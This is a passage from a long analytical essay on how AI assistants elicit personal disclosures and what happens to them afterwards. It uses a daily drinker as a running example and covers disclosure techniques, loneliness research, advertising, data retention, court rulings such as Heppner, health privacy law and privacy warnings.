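The duties in the two columns depend on each other. If the company has given the model no accurate information about human reviewers, the model cannot tell the drinker the truth about them and should admit that it does not know. Nor can the company fulfil every duty with a notice at sign-up. Lange argues that a general warning about sycophancy fails when people need it, because they forget it or assume the present answer is an exception. The model therefore has to avoid flattering them at the time.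 But Lange also warns that better answers do not remove the conflict of interest, since the company still profits from engagement and decides how to train the next version.

### Whether people must disclose more to machines

None of the four grounds depends on people telling a machine more than they would tell a human. A company invites reliance by the way it presents its product, and a record of what the drinker said can hurt them even if they have told a doctor the same thing. The assistant should use what it knows about their drinking even if they tell everyone. Zhou and colleagues found that people disclose about equally to human and artificial partners, but this does not justify companies taking less care.

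A duty also does not always require a misunderstanding. A drinker who knows exactly who can read the conversation is still entitled to careful advice. Only the ground of mistaken consent depends on a false belief, and it can apply even to a short disclosure, since one sentence about daily drinking can matter in a custody dispute. The amount and intimacy of what someone discloses affect how much harm a company can do, and so how much protection it should provide, but not whether the consent was mistaken.

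Whether consent was mistaken depends on whether the person would have written the same thing had they known the facts. If the drinker would have kept silent, the company obtained the secret through the drinker's mistake, even if the drinker would have told a human interviewer everything.

Patients can see that a doctor is listening and taking notes, but chatbot users may see nothing to remind them that anyone could be reading. If that makes them less guarded, a notice they accepted months ago will not be enough to correct the mistake. The company would have to remind them when they are about to confide.

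## How far an assistant may draw people out

An assistant has to ask a daily drinker some questions before it can give safe advice, but the methods that make people willing to answer also lead them to say more than the advice requires. A doctor with other patients waiting has little reason to prolong the conversation, while a company may profit from a longer conversation and a fuller record of it. The company's assistant therefore needs a limit other than time.

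### Techniques that increase disclosure

The simplest technique is the follow-up question. The assistant asks for more about a detail in the last answer, which shows that the answer registered and can make it feel rude to stop. In reply to the message about drinking, it might ask when the habit began, then what was happening in the person's life at the time, then how they feel about it now. Each question is a small step from the one before, though few people would have answered the last if it had come first. Follow-ups are more reliable at getting people to say more than at getting them to go deeper. In the experiment by Guven and colleagues, students wrote more for the interviewer that asked more questions, but their answers were no more specific.

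An assistant can also express empathy before it asks a question, for example by writing that hiding a habit from a partner sounds exhausting. Users have told interviewers that they share more when a chatbot seems empathetic. The same sentence encourages disclosure equally well whether the next question is about seizures or has no bearing on the advice.

People also tend to answer a personal disclosure with one of similar intimacy. In 2000 the marketing scholar Youngme Moon tested whether they do this with a computer. Her program gave facts about itself before its questions. For instance, it mentioned that users rarely needed its full speed, then asked about the person's own disappointments. People disclosed more to it than to a computer that only asked questions. The facts were true, but presenting them this way hinted that the computer felt disappointment, which it could not.

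Later tests have had mixed results. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* cites one self-disclosing chatbot that encouraged users to share deeper thoughts over time, and another whose deep disclosures did not create intimacy. *When AI chatbots understand emotions* describes research in which a chatbot's personal revelations increased users' disclosure and trust because people saw the chatbot as more human. If that explanation is right, the technique works partly by leading people to think the chatbot is more human than it is.

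*Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (Oh, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which some people talked to a chatbot with an invented life. The system first asked each of 210 people about a career worry, checking after every two turns whether it had enough information and stopping once it did. For one group, it then wrote five fictional characters who had faced a similar worry, such as a 26-year-old computer science graduate who had struggled to break into AI research, and each person chose one to talk to. A second group got a chatbot that made brief, generic remarks about its own feelings, and a third got one that made none.

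Among the 170 people whose sessions the researchers kept, the invented character received the highest ratings for rapport, especially personal relevance, and for engagement. These ratings do not show that people told the character more. The experiment also gives little support for using such a character to obtain information, because the system had already learned each person's worry and circumstances by plain questioning before the character appeared.

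Memory across conversations lets an assistant ask about the drinking again a week later. That spares the person from repeating a painful story, but it also keeps the subject open. Memory may make the first confession harder, since people in the experiment by Cox and colleagues who began with loneliness were more comfortable with a chatbot that said it would forget. A human-like persona does not reliably draw out secrets either. The review *From robots to chatbots* describes a counselling experiment in which users disclosed less when the chatbot had a visual cue, as Pickard and Roster's students did when their interviewer had a face.

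A technique that gets people to disclose more may not help them. *Alter egos alter engagement* tested a wellbeing chatbot that used perspective-taking, in which people consider a matter from another standpoint. The perspective-taking group wrote more and went deeper than a control group. But both groups improved about equally on the readiness measures the chatbot was meant to raise, and the perspective-taking group was more sceptical afterwards.

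### Whether confiding helps

A company could defend drawing people out if confiding did them good. In 2018 Ho, Hancock and Miner had 98 people chat online with a partner they believed was either a chatbot or a person. According to *Replika in the Metaverse*, an article on empathetic chatbots, those who disclosed to the supposed chatbot gained as much emotionally and psychologically as those who disclosed to the supposed person, and the benefit came from disclosing feelings rather than facts. But if the two groups were equal in size, the experiment had less than an even chance of detecting a difference smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations, and it covered only one conversation.

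Short conversations can relieve loneliness too. The experiments in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) found that an AI companion did so about as well as another person. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?* reports that a bot instructed to be useless had no effect, a helpful but unemotional one had a small effect, and a friendly, empathetic one had the largest. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) attributes the relief to feeling heard. A rule against expressing empathy would therefore remove a benefit as well as a way of getting people to talk.

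UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports a two-week trial in which students texted a chatbot, texted another student, or kept a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, although the chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners did. The students were more likely to return a person's care than a chatbot's, and one of the researchers suggested that giving support is part of what relieves loneliness. However, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* points out that the paired students had briefly met face to face beforehand, which favoured the human partners in the comparison.

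*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab that had 981 adults use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The trial randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voice modes, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. The paper's March 2025 version reported that personal topics left people slightly lonelier than a free choice did. That estimate adjusted for time spent with the chatbot, but the assigned topic itself affected that time, which averaged 5.1 minutes a day for personal topics and 6.0 for a free choice. The adjustment therefore lost some of the protection against bias that random assignment provides. A revised version reports no significant effect of any assigned condition.

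Participants who chose to use the chatbot more ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. Since nobody assigned them to heavier use, loneliness may have led them to use it more. All participants had a chatbot, so the trial also cannot show whether having one helped or hurt.

In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, the French economists Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked a random half of their participants to hold at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the rest carried on as usual. The study included 12,365 adults, according to Osmonbekov's (2026) Fortune article, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*. Those asked to talk to an AI found the conversations pleasant. Compared with the control group, however, they ended the month lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood,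 and they ate more dinners alone and saw less of their friends and families.

Because participants were randomly assigned to receive the request, the trial is much better evidence of cause than a survey of users, but it doesn't show how the harm came about. The researchers' plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), proposed that AI might replace time with other people, encourage people to brood on their problems, or deepen their grievances by taking their side in quarrels. The researchers never saw the conversations, and participants counted for themselves the days they complied. No group wrote about its troubles in a diary or discussed them with a friend every day, so some of the harm might come from dwelling on personal matters daily, with or without an AI.

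Such a large trial can also detect a harmful effect that is small. The plan assumed that 8,000 people would finish, enough to reliably detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. With a difference that size, a random person from the conversation group would have a 52% chance of being lonelier than a random person from the control group.

The trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), describes the intervention as a nudge to have daily conversations. The participants had not come to an assistant with a problem, so the trial applies more to an app that prompts its users every evening to talk about their day than to a drinker who asks how to stop. It is good evidence against building such prompts to relieve loneliness.

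Using AI less seems to have the opposite effect. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, randomly assigning them to abstain for two weeks or one day. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely and saw more people in person, but their mood and wider well-being did not change significantly. However, most participants used ChatGPT to get things done, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said they had taken questions to friends or colleagues instead. If AI increases loneliness by replacing such contact, the French result may be due less to confiding than to the time and company the conversations displaced.

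A pleasant fifteen minutes with a chatbot may relieve someone's loneliness that evening and so remove their reason to phone a friend. This could also explain why the results of the trials differ from those of the short experiments.

### Companion users who disclose more

The study people most often cite against confiding in chatbots is a survey, and it cannot show cause. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities. About 12% said companionship was their main reason for using it. These users reported lower well-being than the others, and the gap was wider among people more willing to disclose to their chatbots.

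The researchers estimated this with a regression in which the effect of disclosure could differ between the two kinds of user. For people who mainly wanted something else, such as entertainment, each step up in disclosure went with slightly higher well-being (0.08). For companionship users the slope was lower by 0.38:

0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30

Disclosure was associated with lower well-being only among people who came for companionship, and even that result depended on how the researchers identified them. When the researchers classified people by how they described their relationship with the chatbot, the difference in slopes shrank to −0.11 and could have been due to chance.

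SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026), a blog post about the study's publication in *Nature Human Behaviour* that August, concludes that confiding in a chatbot works "in the wrong direction". Zhang and colleagues are more careful, pointing out that people with low well-being may be more likely to seek a companion and to tell it more. The chats that 237 participants donated make this plausible, since the more revealing ones were largely about distress, and 18% concerned suicidal thoughts. Someone in that state would probably score low on well-being whether or not they told a chatbot about it.

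Other surveys have the same difficulty. The French research centre CRÉDOC found that 40% of people who use AI for relationships or emotional support always or often feel alone, compared with 18% of everyone else. Following people over time helps only partly. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* tracked more than 2,000 adults for a year. On a single question about emotional isolation, more social chatbot use predicted more loneliness later. On a broader measure, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not predict feeling more disconnected.

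This evidence does not show that confiding is good for people, so a company cannot use that claim to justify extra questions. It also does not support critics who claim that one frank conversation with an assistant is harmful.

### What companies can do with the answers

Advertising gives a company a reason to seek information that its assistant does not need in order to give advice. If someone asks about their drinking, the advice depends on how much they drink each day, while their income and the name of their insurer would help to sell them a place in a clinic. The company can put this person in a category and charge clinics to reach people in it without sharing the conversation, so a promise never to sell conversations does not prevent this practice.

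Companies' advertising policies have relied on excluding sensitive subjects. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI features to personalise content and advertisements, but would not choose advertisements on the basis of topics such as health, sexual orientation or religion. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that advertisements in ChatGPT would not influence answers or appear near subjects such as health and politics. Both policies depend on how software classifies messages. "I drink every day" is plainly about health, but "I keep lying to my partner about where I've been" may be classified as a relationship question even if the person has been at a bar.

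Personalisation can use the same stored fact to help a person or to work against them. An assistant that remembers that a person has a drinking problem can leave wine out of a dinner menu. A company could also use that fact to time a notification for when the person tends to feel low, because they are most likely to open the app then. A rule that limits only what companies may collect would treat these two uses alike, so the rule has to limit how companies use the information as well.

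Engagement targets are harder to see from outside because they affect the questions themselves. If a company rewards a model in training for longer conversations, the model may learn to end its answers by inviting the user to say more, even if nobody decided that it should. Design can change how long people talk. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people assigned to an emotionally expressive voice spent 6.2 minutes a day with ChatGPT, against 4.4 for those assigned to text, and the design caused that difference. Longer use is only correlated with loneliness, but a company that sets out to lengthen personal conversations should have to show that they do no harm.

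### A limit on asking

An AI adviser should ask only for the information it needs to give advice, and it should say why it is asking. It should not invent a personal history to get people to disclose more, and the company that runs it should not use their answers against them.

A question meets the first requirement if some plausible answer would change what the assistant says next. For a drinker who has asked how to stop, it divides the possible questions like this:

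| Question | Could the answer change the advice? |
|---|---|
| How much do you drink, and for how long have you drunk that much? | Yes, because heavier and longer drinking makes withdrawal more dangerous |
| Have you ever had a seizure, or felt shaky or confused after stopping? | Yes, because someone who has should not stop without medical help |
| What medicines do you take? | Yes, because some are dangerous in combination with alcohol or with treatment for withdrawal |
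| Will anyone be with you when you stop? | Yes, because someone may have to call for help |
| Why have you hidden it from your partner? | Not unless the person wants advice about telling them |
| What was your childhood like? | Not for the question of how to stop safely |

Developers can test whether a model's question affects its advice by giving the model different answers and comparing the advice that follows. If the advice never changes, the model was using the question to collect information for some other purpose, or only to keep the conversation going. Oh and colleagues built a chatbot that checks during the conversation whether it has enough information.

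An assistant can give its reason for asking in one sentence, such as "I'm asking about seizures because stopping suddenly can cause them". The person can then judge whether to answer, and may add something relevant that the assistant had not thought to ask. But someone determined to stop at home may deny having had a seizure to get the answer they want. Doctors run the same risk when they explain their questions. The assistant can reduce it by asking first and giving the reason straight afterwards, or by saying what it would advise in either case.

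The ban on invented history rules out the most effective chatbot in the experiment by Oh and colleagues, at least for users who might take its story as true. An assistant can still offer the comfort of shared experience by truthfully telling the drinker that many people hide their drinking from a partner, or by passing on what a real person has published about giving up. It can also describe itself accurately, as Moon's computer did, as long as it does not imply feelings it has no grounds to claim. A user who asks to talk to a fictional character is in a different position, because they know the story is invented.

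A limit on the number of questions would make an assistant's advice worse, but this limit requires the drinker's assistant to ask more than many chatbots would, because four of the questions in the table bear on whether the person could die. The risk that asking less will worsen the advice is greater where nobody can tell in advance which facts matter. Someone who asks for help with insomnia may be sleeping badly because they are afraid of the person beside them, and questions about caffeine won't reveal that. An open question, such as whether anything else has been going on, passes the test because some of the likely answers would change the advice completely. If the person says no, asking again in different words seldom passes, unless something they have written suggests otherwise.

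The test also needs adjusting for people who want to talk rather than get advice. For them, a question about how something felt may be what they came for. Their purpose then sets the limit, so the assistant may help them say what they want to say, but should let them change the subject or leave. It should not raise the subject again in a later conversation unless they have asked it to.

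## What users expect to stay private, and what does

Even when an assistant asks a drinker only the necessary questions, the company that runs it still has the answers. Who can read them later, and for how long, depends on the company's policies, the user's settings and occasionally a judge's order.

### What users believe

There is little research on what people think happens to their chats. Chiu and Foote asked 15 users of AI companions who could see their data, whom it belonged to and how much of it they could delete. Many were uncertain, or felt powerless over what the company did. They were still careful about what they shared. One, for example, discussed relationships and sex with a chatbot but shared only secrets in the "medium range". Chiu and Foote recruited partly from a Reddit forum for Replika users, who may have thought about the subject more than most people.

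Most of the users whom the Imagining the Digital Future Center surveyed also lacked strong trust in their privacy, but lawyers who work on criminal cases describe people who mistakenly thought their chats were private. One of them, Adam Woody, said that such chats hold thoughts and feelings that people "don't believe anybody else is going to see", according to a Washington Post review, *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026). Ilia Kolochenko, an attorney and cybersecurity expert, told ABC 17 News that suspects believe their chats will remain confidential. But these lawyers are talking about people whose chats incriminated them, and anyone who expected the police to read a chat would have typed less and would not have come to a lawyer's attention this way.

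### One message, from the text box onwards

Suppose the drinker signs in to a personal account with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini and types, "I drink every day and my partner doesn't know. How do I stop?" The message goes to the company's servers. According to the Daily Herald's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations*, a messaging app such as Signal can encrypt a message so that even Signal cannot read it, but OpenAI and Anthropic have to see a question to answer it.

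The company then stores the message. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), it also collects the user's IP address, device details and approximate location, so a false name does not make the drinker anonymous. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, logged a revision of the policy in September 2026, but the changes it describes mostly concern advertising and products other than ordinary chat.

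| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved chat | Stays until the user deletes it | Stays for five years if the user allows training | Stays for 18 months, unless the user picks another period |
| Deleted chat | Goes within 30 days, with exceptions | Goes within 30 days in most cases | Goes, but chats that reviewers have seen stay for up to three years |
| Temporary chat | Goes within 30 days, with exceptions | Available as an "incognito chat" | Stays for 72 hours |
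| Use in training | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, unless the user turns off "Keep activity" |

An assistant with a memory feature may also save the fact that the person drinks, separately from the conversation. OpenAI lists deleting a conversation and deleting a saved memory as different steps, so someone who deletes only the conversation may leave the saved memory in place.

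Software also scans the message. OpenAI says it looks for signs of danger in chats and passes some to human reviewers, who can report a threat to the police. Such software probably wouldn't flag a message about daily drinking, but it might flag a later one about despair.

People may read the message for more ordinary reasons. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) explains that reviewers check a subset of chats for poor, inaccurate or harmful answers and suggest better ones. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside contractors, but this doesn't remove a name, street or workplace that the drinker has typed. The notice tells users, "Please don't enter confidential information that you wouldn't want a reviewer to see". Turning off Keep activity stops reviewers from reading future chats to improve the service, but they may still read them to protect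 Google, its users or the public. The same applies to temporary chats.

Training policies have similar exceptions. Anthropic (2025) told existing users that they had to make a choice about training by 8 October 2025 to keep using Claude. In its log of policy changes, the company describes this as using chats "if you choose to allow us to". *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because Anthropic may now train on chats unless the user disables the setting. Users learn more from the second description about what happens if they do nothing. According to ConductAtlas's summary of the policy that took effect in July 2026, opting out does not cover chats that Anthropic has flagged for safety review or that users have sent feedback on.

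Feedback can reveal more than people intend. If a Gemini user has turned off Keep activity and then reports a bad answer, Google collects up to the last 24 hours of their chats along with the report. Specially trained staff review this material, and Google may keep it for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. Someone who reports a poor answer about alcohol withdrawal could also be sending Google what they said earlier about their drinking.

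Some users also give others access to their chats by creating a public link or using an account that their employer manages. The administrators of a ChatGPT business account may be able to read what employees type. If OpenAI were sold or went bankrupt, users' data could go to the new owner along with the company's other assets.

The last exception is legal. OpenAI keeps data for longer than 30 days if the law requires it, and may share data with authorities or other third parties if it decides, "in our sole discretion", that someone has broken its terms. Under OpenAI's (2025) policy on US law enforcement requests, it will preserve a user's data for 90 days after a valid request and can extend that by another 90. A private lawsuit can also lead to longer retention. After The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, a court ordered the company to keep chats that it would otherwise have deleted.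 In its response to the newspaper's demands, OpenAI repeated its 30-day rule with an exception for what it is "required to retain". For a while, that exception applied to users who had nothing to do with the dispute.

### How chats reach a court

The Washington Post searched public records and local news and found 12 court cases in two years that cited chatbot logs. Waldvogel and De Vynck point out that the true number is unknown because neither police nor the parties to a lawsuit have to present everything they obtain.

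In many of these cases, the chats came from the user's own device, not the company. Woody's client, a student in Missouri, let police search his phone. They found that on the night someone damaged 17 cars in a campus car park, he had asked ChatGPT whether anyone could know it was him. In Michigan, a tyre salesman's lawyer volunteered a search of his client's devices to show openness. The search turned up questions to ChatGPT about whether Yahoo could recover a deleted email, and the judge ordered the salesman to pay some of his former employer's legal fees.

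The case closest to the drinker's involves a teenager, known in court papers as R.K.C., who sued several social media companies over addiction and mental health problems. The companies' lawyers put his conversations with ChatGPT into the public record, including one about what his father had meant by a remark about money and happiness. His lawyers say the chats did not affect how the case ended. But someone who sues over psychological harm makes their state of mind part of the case, and the other side can then ask for records of it. A parent's drinking can become an issue in a custody dispute in the same way.

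Governments request data directly from the companies much less often. OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in the second half of 2025. That was over four times as many as a year earlier, but still few for a service with hundreds of millions of users. The drinker has more reason to worry about a partner with the phone's passcode, or that partner's lawyer, than about a subpoena to OpenAI.

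### The Heppner ruling and the cases that went the other way

The best-known American ruling on chats with an AI assistant, *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026), concerns an executive whom prosecutors accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After Heppner learned that he was a target of the investigation, he used Claude to write reports on his possible defence. FBI agents seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges when they searched his home. The court had to decide whether prosecutors could read the documents they already held, and in February 2026 it ruled that they could.

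Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Rakoff found that Heppner's chats failed the first two parts of that test and probably the third:

- Claude is not a lawyer. Rakoff added that every recognised privilege requires a trusting human relationship, quoting *Against an AI Privilege*, an article by Ira Robbins.
- The chats were not confidential. Under the privacy policy that Heppner had accepted, Anthropic collected what users typed, could train on it and could disclose it to third parties, including regulators.
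- Heppner was not seeking legal advice from a lawyer. Rakoff thought this a closer question, because Heppner meant to discuss the results with his lawyers. But they had not told him to use Claude. If they had, Claude might have counted as their agent.

Rakoff held that the documents did not become privileged when Heppner later sent them to his lawyers. He also held that if Heppner had typed in anything his lawyers had told him in confidence, Heppner had given up the privilege over that information.

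The first reason is enough to settle the case and is hard to dispute under current law. The second is weaker. Rakoff cited Anthropic's February 2025 policy in writing that the company used chats to train Claude, but according to Wheeler, it then trained only on chats from users who had opted in. Anthropic also reserved the right to disclose chats, but many online services do the same. The Texas Lawbook objects that if reserving this right were enough to forfeit the protection for papers prepared for a lawsuit, almost nothing written on a computer would be protected.

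That protection, known as work product, is separate from privilege and keeps one side in a lawsuit from reading what the other has prepared for the case. Rakoff denied this protection too, because Heppner's lawyers had neither asked for the reports nor put their strategy into them. Other courts have been more willing to protect AI use. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan refused in *Warner v. Gilbarco* to let an employer see how a former worker, who was representing herself, had used AI in her lawsuit. The judge found the material barely relevant at most, and held that using ChatGPT had not forfeited its protection, because ChatGPT is a tool and not a person.

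The Texas Business Court reached a similar result on 3 June 2026. The National Law Review's *Everything's Bigger in Texas, Including Work Product Protection for AI Chats* (2026) reports that the court protected a businessman's ChatGPT conversations as work product, although he was not a lawyer, but made his side disclose which of the other side's documents had gone into the tool. The same month, a state judge on Long Island was reported to have blocked a subpoena for a user's ChatGPT records, also as work product. The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026) describes that decision as among the first on demands made to the AI company itself.

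These rulings only partly conflict, because the cases were different. Heppner was a criminal defendant with lawyers, while the others were in civil cases, where the federal rule expressly covers material that a party prepares without a lawyer. But the judges disagree about whether typing something into a chatbot counts as telling an outsider.

None of the wins would help the drinker. Work-product protection covers only what someone writes for a lawsuit, which would not include a question about withdrawal. The psychotherapist privilege would fit better, but on Rakoff's reasoning it would fail because the chatbot is not a therapist. Rakoff also wrote that a user and a platform like Claude do not and could not have the relationship that a client has with a licensed professional who owes fiduciary duties. He was ruling on privilege, so the remark does not bind a court deciding whether a company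 owes its users loyalty. It still counts against Marks's argument that judges could recognise such a duty without new legislation.

### Health privacy law

HIPAA, the main US federal law on health privacy, applies only when certain people or organizations hold the information, although Americans often assume it is protected wherever it goes. The law binds health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and the contractors who handle records for them. If the drinker tells a doctor about the drinking, HIPAA covers the doctor's note, but it usually doesn't cover the same sentence typed into a general assistant. It would normally apply if a clinic supplied the chatbot to its patients, because the chatbot company would then be working for the clinic. Even then, a court could order the clinic to produce the record.

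Other laws offer some protection. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its privacy promises. Washington State requires many companies outside HIPAA to publish a separate policy on consumer health data and get consent for some uses of it. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that Anthropic added a link to such a policy in January 2026.

Utah went further in 2025 with a law on mental health chatbots. A company that offers one may not sell or share users' identifiable health information or what they type, with some exceptions, such as passing it to a health provider at the user's request. The chatbot must also disclose that it is an AI before someone first uses it, again if they return after more than seven days, and whenever they ask. The law covers a chatbot if the company presents it as providing therapy or if a reasonable person would believe it does. It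 probably doesn't cover a general assistant that answers one question about alcohol.

The reminder after seven days is sensible because people forget notices they saw only once. But it doesn't address privacy. A user who reads that no human is on the other end may conclude that no human will see the conversation, and write more freely.

Under European law, protection depends mainly on the kind of information, not on the profession of whoever holds it. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a message about someone's drinking can count as health data, which a company may process only on special grounds such as explicit consent. Users can request a copy of their data or its deletion, and can object to some uses. Google tells European users that it relies on their consent for its memory feature, but on its own and others' "legitimate interests" to improve its models. Legitimate interests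 alone are not enough for health data, so a company that trains models on conversations about drinking needs a further justification. Google also relies on legitimate interests to process what users tell Gemini about other people, such as a drinker's partner.

OpenAI has a separate *Europe privacy policy* (2026), and its Irish subsidiary requires an order authorised by a judge before giving user data to the Irish authorities. Europeans therefore have more control over what a company does with a chat, but they have no privilege that keeps it out of court.

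### Should chats with an AI be privileged?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in 2025 that society protects what people tell a doctor or lawyer, and that "the same level of protection needs to apply to conversations with AI". Legislators would probably have to act first. Laura Abelson, a law professor at Southern Methodist University, told Waldvogel and De Vynck that courts are very unlikely to recognise a legal privilege for these conversations while the field is unregulated.

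The traditional argument for a privilege is that people would otherwise withhold information professionals need. It fits chatbots badly, because people already confide in them without a privilege. But some of them mistakenly believe that nobody else will see the chat, and they may learn otherwise from cases like R.K.C.'s. The argument for a privilege gets stronger as users become better informed.

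A privilege would also hide evidence of crimes. Existing privileges deal with this partly by excluding clients who use a lawyer's help to commit a crime. With a similar exception, the privilege wouldn't cover someone who planned a fraud with a chatbot, but it would still protect the Missouri student, who asked his questions after the damage was done. He could have asked a lawyer the same things in confidence, but he was typing to ChatGPT at 3:47 in the morning, when few people talk to a lawyer. A privilege covering everything people type into an assistant would hide far more evidence than the one for lawyers does.

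Another objection is that a privilege would protect the companies. Families of people killed in shootings are suing OpenAI, arguing that its safeguards were inadequate. If the company could invoke the privilege, it could withhold the best record of how its product behaved. Giving the privilege to the user, as the law does for a lawyer's client, and letting it pass to the user's estate would partly solve this problem. A family suing over a suicide could then waive it, though the victims of a shooting could not waive the gunman's. In the copyright litigation, a judge found that OpenAI would probably have to produce 20 million chat logs with identifying details removed, according to the National Law Review's *Your AI Conversations Are Not Privileged* (2026). Even a privilege that belonged to users might have spared OpenAI from producing them, since nobody could ask every user involved for a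 waiver.

A narrower privilege would meet much of this criticism. It could cover only conversations in which someone seeks advice about their health or legal position, with exceptions for planned crimes and serious danger. It could also be limited to services that neither train on those conversations nor let staff read them routinely, so companies would have to give up those practices for their users' conversations to be protected. Judges would sometimes have to read a chat in private to decide whether it qualified, but they already do this with lawyers' documents. Robbins's objection would remain, because no licensed person would be accountable for the advice.

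### What the assistant should say, and when

Rakoff held that Anthropic's privacy policy put Heppner on notice. That may be enough to decide a claim of privilege, but it is a poor way to inform the drinker. People see the policy when they sign up, before they have a particular secret to weigh against it, and the terms may have changed by the time they have one. Anthropic changed its policy in January and July 2026, and Google updated its notice in October.

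It would be better to warn people just before a sensitive disclosure, but an assistant seldom gets the chance. The drinker, for example, reveals the secret in the first message. A company could scan the text box before the person presses send, but unless the scan ran on the person's own device, the company would be reading words the person had not yet decided to share. Without such a scan, the assistant can first warn the drinker when it asks how much they drink, before they disclose more.

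A third approach lets people remove details afterwards. Li, Xiao and Li (2026) tested this in *Disclose with Care*, where a chatbot interviewed 188 Americans about using AI in job interviews. The questions ranged from education and work history to AI use that people had hidden. After the interview, 66 people submitted their transcripts unedited, and another 62 could edit theirs freely. For the remaining 60, a language model underlined details that might identify them, such as names, dates and employers, and offered to replace each with a label or something vaguer, like "local school district" for "Lincoln School District". Everyone who could edit knew this in advance.

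| | No editing | Free editing | Editing with AI suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying details per message in the final transcript | 0.247 | 0.259 | 0.107 |
| Change in identifying details after editing | Not applicable | 2.6% more | 41.2% fewer |
| Participants who removed some | Not applicable | 22.6% | 71.2% |
| Average quality of answers (0 to 8) | 4.92 | 5.24 | 4.95 |

People who edited their transcripts without help ended up with more identifying details in them than before, because they mostly corrected typing errors or added to their answers. Yet they felt almost as much in control of their privacy as people who were given suggestions (3.92 against 4.08 on a five-point scale), and just as confident about what they had shared. An edit button alone may therefore give people a false sense of safety.

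The suggestions did not noticeably harm the answers. Li and colleagues report no significant difference in quality between the three groups, although their confidence intervals suggest that free editing produced slightly better answers than the other two. That would make sense if people used the editing to finish what they had meant to say.

The people with the most identifying details to remove removed the smallest share of them. The quarter of the group with the fewest details began with an average of 3.5 and removed 62% of them. The quarter with the most began with 13.3 and removed 36%, which would leave about eight or nine.

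The tool also serves researchers better than it serves the drinker, because it hides who is speaking but leaves what they said. Participants edited nearly half of their messages about their education, but almost none about their attitudes or their hidden use of AI. With the names removed, a stranger who read "I drink every day" could not tell who wrote it, but a partner who opened the laptop could, and so could a court that knew whose account it was. Editing also cannot take back what was already sent. In the experiment, the full text had already gone to OpenAI's models, under terms that allowed storage for up to 30 days.

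One advantage of editing the record afterwards is that the assistant can still use the exact details it needs to work out its advice, such as how much someone drinks. Those details need not stay in the record once the person has the answer. A company could offer to remove them then, provided it also deleted the original version and any memory made from it.

Any warning may silence someone who needs help. A drinker, for example, might close the window after reading that staff may see the conversation. Nobody has measured how often this would happen with a secret of that kind. Li and colleagues mention this risk for reminders during a chat but leave it to future research. The nearest evidence, from the experiment by Cox and colleagues, is mildly reassuring because people did not write significantly less to a chatbot that said it would remember them. But the most sensitive subject there was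 loneliness, a milder secret than addiction, and a chatbot with a memory is less alarming than a stranger reading the transcript.

The assistant can avoid much of the danger by putting the safety advice first. The drinker has already sent the secret, so a privacy warning a few lines into the reply protects as much as one at the top. The reply could begin with the danger of sudden withdrawal and the symptoms that need urgent care. Before asking its questions, it could add: "This chat is saved, and staff may read some chats. You can answer without naming anyone." Someone who leaves at that point already has the most important information. If a person seems to be in immediate danger, the notice can wait until they are safe, unless they ask about privacy.

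Repeating a privacy reminder in every conversation would soon make it useless because, as Weisband and Kiesler observed in 1996, people get used to warnings. A company should therefore save reminders for moments when they could change what someone does: when a person first raises an intimate matter, writes that nobody can read the chat, is about to create a public link, or sends feedback that will include earlier messages. A small permanent label is easy to add, but people will stop noticing it.

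If a user asks who can read the chat, the assistant should answer accurately, even if the answer is inconvenient for the company. Because policies change after a model's training ends, the company has to keep the assistant's information up to date, including whether this user has turned off training on their chats. The assistant should also not oversell the alternatives. For example, it should not call a temporary chat in Gemini "private", because the chat stays on Google's servers for 72 hours and reviewers may still see it for safety reasons.

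Deleting a conversation from a shared laptop is a reasonable way to keep it from a partner. But the law may require someone in a custody case, or expecting one, to preserve relevant records, and a judge can penalise destroying them. An assistant that knows about the dispute should suggest asking a lawyer before deleting anything.

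## When a disclosure signals danger

A partner or a lawyer has to seek out the drinker's chat, but a company may also disclose it unprompted. Suppose the drinker writes a week later that they would rather not wake up tomorrow. The assistant can reply with support and a helpline number. The company could also alert a relative or the police, which might save the drinker's life or send officers to the door of someone who was only exhausted. Therapists have made this choice under legal rules for half a century.

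### What the law asks of therapists

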